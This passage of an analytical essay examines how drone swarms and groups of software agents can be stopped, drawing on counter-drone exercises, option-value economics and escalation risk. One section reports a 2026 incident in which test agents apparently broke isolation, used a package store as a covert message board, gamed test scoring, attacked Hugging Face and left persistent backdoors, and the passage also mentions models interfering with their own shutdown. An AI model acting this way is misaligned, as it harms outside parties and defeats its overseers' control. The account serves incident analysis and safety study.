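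More than 50 companies attended a planning event in August, where soldiers also tested individual sensors. In the Army's own account, *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026), a sergeant said that no single sensor could deal with the full range of drones.

Other exercises tested weapons but published few results. US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, held Falcon Peak 26.2 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in September 2026 to try out interceptor drones, shotgun-based systems and sensors. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at least 20 companies took part, with 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept drones, but gives no success rate. Vincent photographed a pile of drone wreckage, which confirms that some interceptions worked.

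US and allied soldiers practised against each other in Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, sometimes with tens of drones at a time. Around the same time, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that there were "not good solutions" anywhere in the world for swarms attacking an Apache helicopter, according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026). He was arguing for a change in how the Army fights, which gave him reason to stress the danger, but he had little reason to play down a working defence.

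Groups could become much larger. Root (2026), in *184th Wing Point Defense Battle Lab tests autonomous drone swarms*, reports that on 7 May 2026 companies working with the Kansas Air National Guard demonstrated how one operator could coordinate up to 1,000 small drones, but does not specify how many were in the air. Stopping 1,000 drones at a rate of one every 5 seconds would take about 83 minutes.

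### Who is underneath

Drones disabled in flight can fall, which would be much more dangerous at a stadium or airport than over a field. When Epirus's Leonidas electromagnetic weapon disabled 49 drones at Camp Atterbury, they crashed into a nearby field, according to Army Recognition's *US Army Demonstrates Epirus Leonidas Electromagnetic Weapon to Neutralize 49 Drones Simultaneously* (2025). Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) quotes Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, as saying the weapon would be needed "at stadiums and airports".

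If each falling drone hits anyone within half a metre of where it lands, an area of about 0.8 square metres, 49 drones falling on a full stand with two spectators per square metre would hit about 77 people. If they fell on a park with one person per 1,000 square metres, the expected number would be 0.04. Even a single impact can be serious, as it was when a drone hit a boy in Orlando.

A disabled drone also keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power 100 metres up while flying at 20 metres per second falls for about four and a half seconds and lands 90 metres further on. Defenders who want it to land in an empty car park therefore have to disable it well before it gets there. Epirus did something like this with one drone, but doing so with 49 would need a much larger empty area.

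Epirus calls its weapon "low-to-no collateral", meaning it does little or no unintended damage. European Security & Defence warns that microwave weapons in general can damage unprotected electronics nearby. A narrow, well-aimed beam reduces that risk, but disabled drones can still fall on people.

Northern Command faces the same problem. Its director of operations, Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, said that the next Falcon Peak counter-drone demonstration would be its first in a city, and that unintended damage would be a main concern. He also said that there was little around the desert runway at Yuma for the defences to interfere with (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*). Success at Yuma is therefore limited evidence of how the defences would perform in a city.

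The Army is also testing interceptor drones as a less destructive option. Paratroopers held the first operational test of one, the Bumblebee V2, on 22 April 2026 (Scher, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, paratroopers test new counter-UAS*). Its developers were still adding the ability to autonomously identify and intercept targets in the air. The U.S. Army's *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense* (2026) quotes the view that a way to physically stop drones with little unintended damage is "essential" at home.

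An interceptor that rams one drone does little against a swarm large enough to overwhelm the defenses. Microwaves can disable many drones at once, all of which then fall. Over a city, defenders may have to choose between letting some drones through and dropping all of them on the people below. Dropping them early is probably better if they carry explosives and are heading for a crowd, but shooting down unarmed drones that are merely off course could easily do more harm than leaving them alone.

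### Whether a swarm can always be shot down

Shooting down a swarm can be a reasonable alternative to a stop order, for example when eight drones are crossing an empty desert in clear weather. A defence that stops one drone every 5 seconds needs 40 seconds to stop all eight. The drones cover 800 metres in that time, and the wreckage probably lands on sand.

The objection fails for 100 drones that appear over rooftops 300 metres from a busy square. They arrive in 15 seconds, and the same defence can stop only three in that time, even if identifying them takes no time. A microwave weapon might stop far more, but only if it were already in place, and the drones could then fall on the square. A Northern Command spokesperson told Vincent at Yuma that by the time a drone is visible to the naked eye, it may be too late to stop it.

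An operator can shoot down its own swarm more easily than an enemy's because it knows how many drones there are, what they carry and roughly where they were when contact was lost. It can also have defences ready before take-off, as the Army did for its single grenade-dropping drone at Grafenwoehr.

Force therefore works best as a back-up to a stop order that has already halted most of the swarm. If the order reaches 98 of 100 drones, a defence that stops one every 5 seconds needs 10 seconds to stop the other two, once it has found them. If the operator's transmitter fails and all 100 fly on, the same defence needs more than eight minutes, and the last drone could travel ten kilometres in that time.

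## Groups of software agents

A software agent is a running program, now usually built on an AI language model, that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Like robots in a swarm, several hundred agents can exchange messages, divide up work and keep going after some stop. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI did not find out until more than a week after the attack began.

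### Cutting computing power and credentials

A drone carries its own computer and battery, but a software agent depends on whoever owns the machine it runs on. A company that owns all the machines can stop 1,000 agents without any of them having to receive or act on a message. Researchers have reported experiments in which language models interfered with their own shutdown, but an owner can still stop such a model by cutting its computing power from somewhere the model can't reach.

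Safe states are also less of a problem for software agents, because a program that stops won't fall and injure someone as a drone might. Stopping can still cause problems, for example if it leaves a hospital's records only partly updated.

The company can also revoke the agents' credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let them use other systems. This cuts off even an agent that nobody can find, as long as it depends on those credentials.

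Both methods work only on systems and passwords the company controls. It can't switch off a copy of an agent on someone else's computer or cancel a password that another company issued. Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse changes it has already made elsewhere.

### How isolated agents came to work together

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined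 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and used it as a message board. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

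Nobody had appointed a leader. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger computing budget. The newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Other agents later coordinated the attack. The group thus formed its own chain of command, as the robots of Zhu and colleagues did.

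The agents issued their own stop orders, posting words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from interfering with shared files, with mixed results. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. These rules applied only among the agents, and OpenAI's staff could not use them to stop the agents.

The agents' communications were much more centralised than their decisions. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the package store were in one part of it, so closing the store would have cut most of the links between agents. OpenAI had already taken the store offline on 5 July, days before the attack, after agents in an earlier test overloaded it. It revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, but by the afternoon of 8 July agents were using the new store as a message board.

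| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing the store; the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI closes and rebuilds the store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at once, at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining attackers |
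| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks new runs of the test |

OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

### What stopped the attack

No known stop order from OpenAI ended the attack. METR could not establish why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, but considers it likely that some outside process ended them unexpectedly. All eleven agents that it identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then.

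The other agents carried on and downloaded private source code from Hugging Face in the first hour of 13 July, almost a day after the mass stop. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 UTC that day. The attack therefore continued for more than 36 hours after its main coordinators stopped. This supports the first premise, that stopping one unit doesn't stop the group, although activity fell sharply. METR attributes the drop partly to the missing agents and partly to the lack of useful results.

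Hugging Face stopped the rest by shutting them out of its systems. It also contacted the cloud company Modal, which locked them out of a customer's account that they had been using as a staging post. METR found that some agents responded to the loss of access by waiting for the service to recover, so they could no longer attack but were still running. Hugging Face was better placed than the operator to stop the attack because the operator didn't know about it.

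OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point, but the people with the power to do so didn't know they needed to. Hugging Face's systems first leaked internal data at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests about eight and a half days later, five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. The alert concerned later agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI came across the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. The later agents gained further access between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests.

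Staff had seen related behaviour on 27 June and chosen to let the test continue, so slow detection is only part of the explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incidents were unaware of the message board and its significance when they rebuilt the store. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise, that people may decide too late, since delivering a stop order was never the main difficulty.

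OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour could still be too long, because Hugging Face's stolen credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first leak. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but engineers have already studied that incident, and the next one will be harder to detect.

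OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond to an alert, which is similar to an expiring permission.

### What had to be repaired afterwards

The agents left behind material that other agents could use, much as ants leave scent trails, except that this material didn't fade. On 19 July, agents that hadn't taken part in the original theft and were built on a different internal model found stolen key material and code from the earlier activity. They used them to regain administrator access to the package store.

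Expiring credentials would have helped only partly. On 9 July, agents had obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, and a one-hour limit would have been safer. But the stolen key let agents create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so OpenAI had to replace the key itself. An expiring permission for a drone would have the same weakness if someone stole the key the operator used to renew it.

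Some agents also left scripts that could report back to the message board after the agents had shut down. Others put a program on Hugging Face's servers that regularly checked for new instructions. Shutting down the agents would have left that program on the servers with no one to instruct it.

The repairs took much longer than stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The company also began rebuilding the affected computer cluster, database and storage, and later removed the package store from that research environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution, but neither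 company's repairs could make the copied data secret again.

OpenAI also had trouble accounting for everything that was running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the family of research models behind most of the attack had been shut down. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. Like the operator of a robot swarm, a company needs an accurate list of its agents to shut them all down, even if it owns every machine and can reach every agent.

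Parts of the public account have changed. Hugging Face first suspected that the agents ran on either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. In fact, they ran mainly on an unreleased research model, with some on GPT-5.6 Sol. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later said its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that its Astra model was not involved.

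The account of the containment is also less well checked than the account of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only a limited period, which ended on 13 July. The details of what OpenAI shut down and rebuilt after that come mostly from the company itself.

### The Conficker worm

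OpenAI's agents ran mostly on computers that one company controlled. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, copied itself from one Windows computer to another. It ran on millions of machines with different owners, so nobody could simply switch it off.

Each infected computer generated a daily list of internet addresses and checked some or all of them for instructions from the worm's creators. The early versions generated 250 addresses a day. Researchers worked out the method and could then predict the lists, so a group of security companies, researchers and internet registries began registering or blocking the addresses before the creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day from April 2009, of which each machine tried 500. The defenders had to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help. If they missed one address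 and the creators used it, about 1% of the machines running that version would check it that day.

The defenders largely blocked this channel, although the newer version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. They could not use the addresses they controlled to order the worm to delete itself, because it accepted only instructions signed by its creators. Changing software on millions of strangers' computers would also have raised legal problems. But the infected machines kept contacting the defenders' addresses, which let researchers estimate how many were left.

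Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten used these contacts in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). They found that nearly a million machines were still infected about six years after the defenders took over the addresses, even though Conficker's creators had abandoned it. National clean-up centres had no visible effect on the number of infections. Blocking the control channel had made the worm much less dangerous but had not halted it, because each owner still had to clean or replace a machine that often seemed to work normally.

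One version of the worm deleted itself on 3 May 2009, as programmed, but left an older version in place. An expiry date can evidently work on machines that nobody can reach, if the programmers include it before release.

### Comparing programs with robots

Neither case involved a robot swarm. The table compares the five premises for software and robots.

| Premise | Software agents | Robots |
|---|---|---|
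| Stopping one unit does not stop the group | True of the July attack, which outlasted its main coordinators | Depends on the design; true in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues |
| A stop order may not reach every unit | Mostly avoidable on machines the operator owns; a serious problem elsewhere | Depends on radio range, obstacles and jamming |
| Units it does not reach may continue | Yes, possibly for years | Depends on the lost-link rule, and usually ends when the energy runs out |
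| People may decide too late | True in July 2026, by days | A delay of seconds may be enough |
| Some acts cannot be undone | Data may leak, though people can rebuild many damaged systems | People may be injured or killed |

Software is easier to stop when one company controls everything it needs to run. A drone with half an hour of battery charge will be on the ground within about half an hour, even if no command reaches it. The Conficker worm had no such limit, because the owners of the infected machines kept paying for the electricity.

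The July attack is weak evidence about how robots would behave. OpenAI's agents could write new programs and invent ways to communicate, whereas most of the robots described so far follow fixed rules and can use only the radios or sensors their designers gave them. The attack also provides no evidence about how often a radio order gets through or whether a drone has somewhere safe to land. Conficker is a poor guide too, because its creators built it to resist removal by outsiders, while the owner of a swarm presumably wants to be able to stop it.

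The inference about people is stronger, since staff who dismiss an early warning about software could also dismiss one about drones. But OpenAI's delay of more than a week is little evidence of how an operator watching a swarm fly would respond, because someone would probably notice within minutes that 100 drones were heading the wrong way.

Robot swarms and groups of software agents may overlap. If a language model in a data centre directed a swarm of drones, the model's owner could end its process almost immediately. The drones would still be in the air, and their lost-link rule would determine what they did next.

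## Which actions cannot be undone

The fifth premise is that units commit some acts before the halt that nobody can undo. This is clearly true of an armed swarm, which may kill someone ten seconds before the stop order takes effect. It is also true of almost any weapon and of many farm machines. To count against swarms in particular, the premise needs an estimate of how many such acts come before the halt, and a reason to think that a swarm is worse in this respect than a bullet or a missile.

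### Irreversible, expensive and beyond recall

Whether an act is irreversible depends on how much it costs to undo and how long that takes. The 427 drones lost in Melbourne were expensive but replaceable. A slow repair can make the same act irreversible for some people but not others. If an inspection drone brings down a power line and engineers need three days to repair it, most households can cope, but the repair comes too late for someone at home on a ventilator with an eight-hour battery.

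Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental decisions, gives the example of clearing an ancient forest for farmland. Foresters may later be able to grow a forest that looks much like the old one, but its ecology will be different.

An action can be impossible to recall without being irreversible in this sense. An artillery shell can't be recalled once the gun fires, but it does little lasting harm if it lands on an empty range. A drone carrying a bomb can turn back at any moment until it attacks, although the damage from the explosion may be permanent. A stop order is useful only between the launch and the effect, an interval that is very short for a shell but may last hours for a drone.

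Small actions can also add up to irreversible damage. Suppose 50 forestry robots each fell one tree a day in an old wood of 1,500 trees. Losing one tree does little harm because seedlings will fill the gap, but after 30 days the wood is gone. A supervisor who checked each robot's activity log separately would find 30 ordinary fellings and no error. Preventing this requires a limit on the group's total, but as with the limit on strikes, robots that lose contact with each other can't keep a shared count.

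### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which anyone can still prevent the irreversible effect. Pilots use the phrase literally, for the point after which an aircraft no longer has enough fuel to get home. Suppose a drone can fly for 30 minutes at 20 metres per second through the air, and sets out with a wind of 5 metres per second behind it. It covers the ground at 25 metres per second on the way out but only 15 on the way back. If *t* is the number of minutes it can fly outwards and still return,

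25*t* = 15(30 − *t*)

so *t* is 11.25 minutes. After that, a recall order can no longer bring the drone home. Nothing looks wrong at this point, because the drone is flying normally with more than 60% of its battery left. If it keeps going and nobody has arranged another landing place, the crash may come nearly 19 minutes later.

The slower the stopping method, the earlier the point of no return. In the illustrative timeline, an operator needed 32 seconds and up to 640 metres to stop a drone, so if trouble starts 500 metres from a crowd, it is already too late for the operator to help. An automatic limit that stops the drone within 60 metres could still work. A weapon dropped from 100 metres takes about four and a half seconds to fall, and no order to the drone can affect it during that time.

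Decades can also pass between an irreversible action and its visible effects. In 1978, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA predicted that satellites in crowded orbits would collide and produce fragments, which would hit other satellites and produce more. Above a certain density, the debris would keep increasing even without further launches. The launch that pushed an orbit past that density would probably seem successful at the time.

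An operator seldom knows exactly when an action will become irreversible. This is a reason to stop the swarm early, but stopping early also has drawbacks.

### What an open choice is worth

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working independently, argued that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more. Economists use this value to weigh decisions that cannot be undone. They usually call it option value, or more precisely quasi-option value, since "option value" also has other meanings in economics.

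Suppose the operator of the forestry robots can clear the wood now for a guaranteed benefit of 100. There is a 30% chance that the wood contains a rare species. Keeping the wood is worth 250 if it does and 20 if it doesn't. A week-long survey would determine whether the species is there, but leaving the robots idle for that week would lose the operator 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
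|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the wood for ever | 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 20 | 89 |
| Wait for the survey, then choose | 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 100 − 10 | 135 |

If the operator has to decide today, clearing the wood looks slightly better than keeping it. But waiting is better than either, because the operator can keep the wood if the survey finds the species and clear it if not. The option value, 35 here, is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better immediate choice. The calculation compares only expected values, so it doesn't assume that the operator is cautious.

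The best general argument for pausing a swarm when in doubt is that the operator can restart it later but can't restore a wood it has cut down. The argument depends on someone learning something during the pause. If the survey could not detect the species, waiting would only reduce the value of clearing from 100 to 90. Similarly, an operator gains little by pausing 100 drones without any way to find out what they were doing.

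The OECD points out, in discussing climate policy, that waiting can also do lasting harm. If the robots are clearing a firebreak as a fire approaches, a week's delay could mean losing the whole wood. In the example, waiting stops being the best choice once the loss from it exceeds 45. There may be even less room for delay when a swarm is searching cold water for survivors, because some of them could die during the pause. Estimates of how much option value matters in practice vary widely. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which ordinary questions about what a forest is worth mattered considerably more than option value. It also cites a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, in which the value of waiting to learn was more than 75% of what they would pay to improve the water.

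### Seven kinds of irreversible act

In the table, an action is "observed" if drones or other automated systems have already done it, whether or not they were a swarm. It is "plausible" if existing technology would be enough to do it, and "speculative" if it would need machines nobody has built.

| Act | What nobody can restore | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | The person | Observed |
| Destroying unique objects or vital infrastructure | The original, or the service while people depended on it | Observed |
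| Releasing hazardous material | The land, water or health it damages | Plausible |
| Provoking an opponent's response | The peace, and whatever the response destroys | Plausible |
| Disclosing data | Secrecy | Observed, with software agents |
| Creating orbital debris | A usable orbit, for decades or longer | Observed with single satellites; plausible for swarms |
| Releasing machines that copy themselves | The ability to find and stop them all | Observed in software; speculative for robots |

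Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that these were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18%. Scharre also notes that 60 Patriot batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries may therefore have had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, which makes the errors look rare.

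Ukraine's "Spider Web" operation used drones to destroy bombers of types that Russia no longer builds. People piloted the drones, but a swarm could do the same damage. Builders may be able to make a good copy of a destroyed medieval bridge, librarians may be able to do so for an archive, and foresters can plant a new wood.

The nearest case involving hazardous material is a strike on 14 February 2025, when a drone with an explosive warhead made a hole in the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that radiation levels outside stayed normal, so the drone damaged a barrier without causing a release. The strike is evidence that an ordinary drone can reach such a site, and weaker evidence about what would happen if one broke through.

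Copying data, as in the Hugging Face attack, can be irreversible even when engineers repair every machine involved. Orbital debris is similar, because a satellite's owner can launch a replacement but can't easily collect the fragments of the old one. In 2009 an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided about 790 kilometres up and produced roughly 2,000 pieces large enough to track. A shared navigation error could cause such a collision in a swarm of satellites that manoeuvre around one another.

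Self-copying robots are much further off. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2005) reported a small tower of robotic cubes that assembled another tower like itself, but people had to supply the finished cubes. A robot that made its own motors and chips from raw material would be a different achievement. If one existed, a partial halt would achieve very little. If a stop order reached 99% of 1,000 robots and the other ten doubled in number every day, there would be 1,000 active robots again within a week. The Conficker worm shows that this worry is reasonable for software, which can be copied with almost no effort.

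### How many acts come before the halt

A rough estimate of the harm done before a halt multiplies three numbers:

expected acts = units × acts per unit per minute × stop latency in minutes

If fifty robots each act once every ten minutes and take two minutes to stop after the stop command is sent, they will take an average of 50 × 0.1 × 2 = 10 actions before they stop. Halving the number of robots, how often they act, or the time they take to stop would each halve that total.

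The average does not show how likely it is that no acts occur. If the acts occur independently and at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. The table uses the same 50 units, and its second and third rows use the latencies of the human operator and the automatic limit described earlier.

| Stop latency | Expected acts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
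| 2 minutes | 10 | 99.995% |
| 32 seconds | 2.7 | 93% |
| 3 seconds | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.12 seconds | 0.01 | 1% |

Reducing the number of acts from ten to fewer than three is a real improvement if each act is spraying the wrong row of cabbages. But even one killing is intolerable, and the automatic limit still leaves a chance of more than one in five that one will happen. Reducing that chance to 1% would require stopping all 50 units in about an eighth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to react to a light.

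The formula assumes that all 50 units are misbehaving. If only one were, the expected number of acts in two minutes would be 0.2 instead of 10. Scharre gives a good reason to plan for the larger figure. A software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every copy, whereas thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same way. He uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a system could do before a person corrects it, and includes its ammunition and range among the factors. If each of the 50 drones could attack only once, the expected number of attacks in two minutes would fall slightly, from ten to nine, and the total could never exceed 50 however long the operator took.

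When even one wrongful act is intolerable, a person has to approve each act beforehand. The unit finds a target, requests approval, and does nothing until a person agrees, just as the bombers waited for a "go" word. The number of wrongful acts then depends much more on how often the person wrongly approves an act than on stop latency.

If each of fifty units needs approval for one action every ten minutes, the swarm sends five requests a minute. At 30 seconds per careful decision, that would keep two and a half people working without a break, so the swarm needs at least three approvers. It needs more if requests come in bunches, as they did when too many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco requested confirmation at once. With too few approvers, either the swarm waits or people start approving requests without checking them. Designers can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only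 for irreversible acts, and not for acts such as taking a photograph.

People who approve a system's actions also make mistakes. People were in the loop for both of the Patriot shootings, and the aircraft were still lost. In support of human approval, Scharre claims only that the crews regained control after the errors and stopped the system from shooting down more friendly aircraft.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

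In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed a short fictional film called *Slaughterbots* at a United Nations meeting. In it, a salesman claims that $25 million worth of tiny drones could wipe out half a city. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, argues that governments should take the idea seriously. His Air Force study *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* argues that they are, and he presents the same argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He means only armed swarms whose units move and choose targets without a person.

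His first reason is scale. A large enough swarm could exceed any casualty threshold for mass destruction, and adding drones mainly takes money and software. He points out that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. He also argues that such swarms cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Nobody could supervise every choice in a massive swarm, and distinguishing a rake from a rifle, or a fighting soldier from a wounded one, may require nearly human intelligence. *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the announcement of a talk he gave to the terrorism research centre START, compares the technology to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and potentially low-yield nuclear weapons.

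The Intel figures are weak support, because the company's Olympic light show was not a swarm. In *Drone swarms*, Verbruggen (2021) judged that no true swarm had yet reached the battlefield. Kallenborn's later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, dates the first combat use to Israel in May 2021, the disputed case mentioned earlier. The disagreement matters less because Kallenborn's argument from scale requires many autonomous drones but doesn't require them to cooperate. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* argues that cheap drones that each pick their own targets are a nearer threat than networked swarms, which would be more complex and expensive.

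Autonomous drones differ from ordinary weapons in that the number of people needed to use them does not grow with the number of weapons. Firing ten thousand rifles at once takes ten thousand people, some of whom may refuse. Scale is a poor way to distinguish swarms from ordinary weapons, since enough rifles or shells would also pass any threshold.

Kallenborn's claim that these swarms are "inherently" unable to discriminate is harder to defend, partly because he himself accepts that the task is easier at sea, where warships have distinctive shapes and nowhere to hide. A swarm that attacked only radar transmitters would hardly need to recognise people, though it could still kill those standing nearby. The War Zone adds that users can set how closely an object must match its target profile before a drone attacks, and that a country fighting for survival might set this threshold low. Whether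 a swarm is indiscriminate therefore depends on its target, its surroundings and its settings. Kallenborn's worry seems justified for a swarm hunting people in a crowded town.

Kallenborn is careful about how much harm to expect. Defences could stop many of the drones, and if small killer drones became common, people might hang nets everywhere. He also found few real attacks to judge by. The closest was in January 2018, when Syrian rebels launched ten crude drones at a Russian base, and each side had reason to lie about the damage. The label "weapon of mass destruction" is also disputed. Kallenborn cites a review that found twenty definitions in use within the US government, and other authors reject the term as vague and open to political abuse. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) defends it.

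Swarms can be easier to stop than chemical weapons. Nobody can call back a cloud of gas, but a designer can give every drone a receiver for stop orders and a permission that expires. A swarm built without either would not have this advantage. Failed drones would also remain dangerous on the ground, and Verbruggen compares them to unexploded cluster munitions.

### Escalation at machine speed

A swarm could also do irreversible harm by starting a fight that people then continue. Scharre argues that this could happen by accident when two sides' autonomous systems meet. Opponents don't show each other their software, so neither side can test how the two systems will interact. If the systems react to each other unexpectedly, the fighting may escalate out of control before anyone understands it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he calls this a "flash war".

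The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to each other. Other researchers dispute that account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

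Markets now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. War has no referee who could do the same. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterward, a remedy that Scharre's comparison leaves out and that has no equivalent for a missile strike. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and most of the index's loss was gone by the end of the day.

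Scharre's best example of the value of delay is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He checked with the ground radars, which showed nothing, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. Waiting had option value because retaliation would have been irreversible and a short delay brought better information. It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war, since nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report.

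Critics question whether armed forces would give up the chance to wait. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article mainly about nuclear weapons, notes that many warnings assume states will act against their own interests, especially leaders' interest in keeping control of escalation. It also acknowledges that leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they have time to think may delegate nuclear decisions in advance or prepare to launch on warning. The article finds too little evidence for an empirical conclusion, but predicts that states confident of surviving a first strike will take fewer risks with AI.

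Physical distance also limits flash war. Software can choose a target in a fraction of a second, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. Flash war is therefore most plausible where the two forces are already close together. Scharre says large-scale fighting at machine speed might take several decades to arrive.

Evidence also suggests that drones can calm a crisis. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran war games in which teams of military officers faced nearly identical scenarios, except that some lost a drone and others a crewed aircraft. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that no team proposed retaliatory strikes after losing a drone, while every team did after losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls this "remote-controlled restraint".

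The games tested how teams respond when a drone is shot down, but Scharre is worried about drones shooting people. A participant said the teams retaliated because the other side had shot at service members, and a swarm that killed soldiers by mistake would give an opponent the same motive. Drones may also make clashes more frequent. Lin-Greenberg told the MIT Security Studies Program that leaders are willing to use drones in disputes because no crew is at risk. If using drones cut the chance of escalation per incident from 10% to 2% but caused ten incidents instead of one, the chance of at least one escalation would rise from 10% to about 18%.

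Rivals could lower the risk by agreeing on procedures before an incident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on naval encounters. It would give both sides a place to share information about the systems they deploy. This is a much weaker safeguard than a circuit breaker, but it could help a commander recognise that an incident was a malfunction.

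### Bullets and missiles

The inability to recall a weapon is not enough to condemn it, since nearly all weapons share this trait, including the bullets armies have used for centuries. But it also matters how much can change between a person's decision and the weapon's effect, and how much the person has left for the weapon to decide.

| Weapon | How long it is active | Does it search for targets? | What a person has chosen |
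|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | A second or two | No | One target |
| HARM anti-radar missile | About four and a half minutes | Very little | A specific known or likely radar |
| Cruise missile | Up to a few hours | Usually not; it checks for a stored target | One target, or a few alternatives |
| Harpy anti-radar drone | More than two and a half hours | Yes, over a wide area | An area where radars are likely |
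| Armed autonomous swarm | Minutes to hours | Yes, possibly as a group | An area and a type of target |

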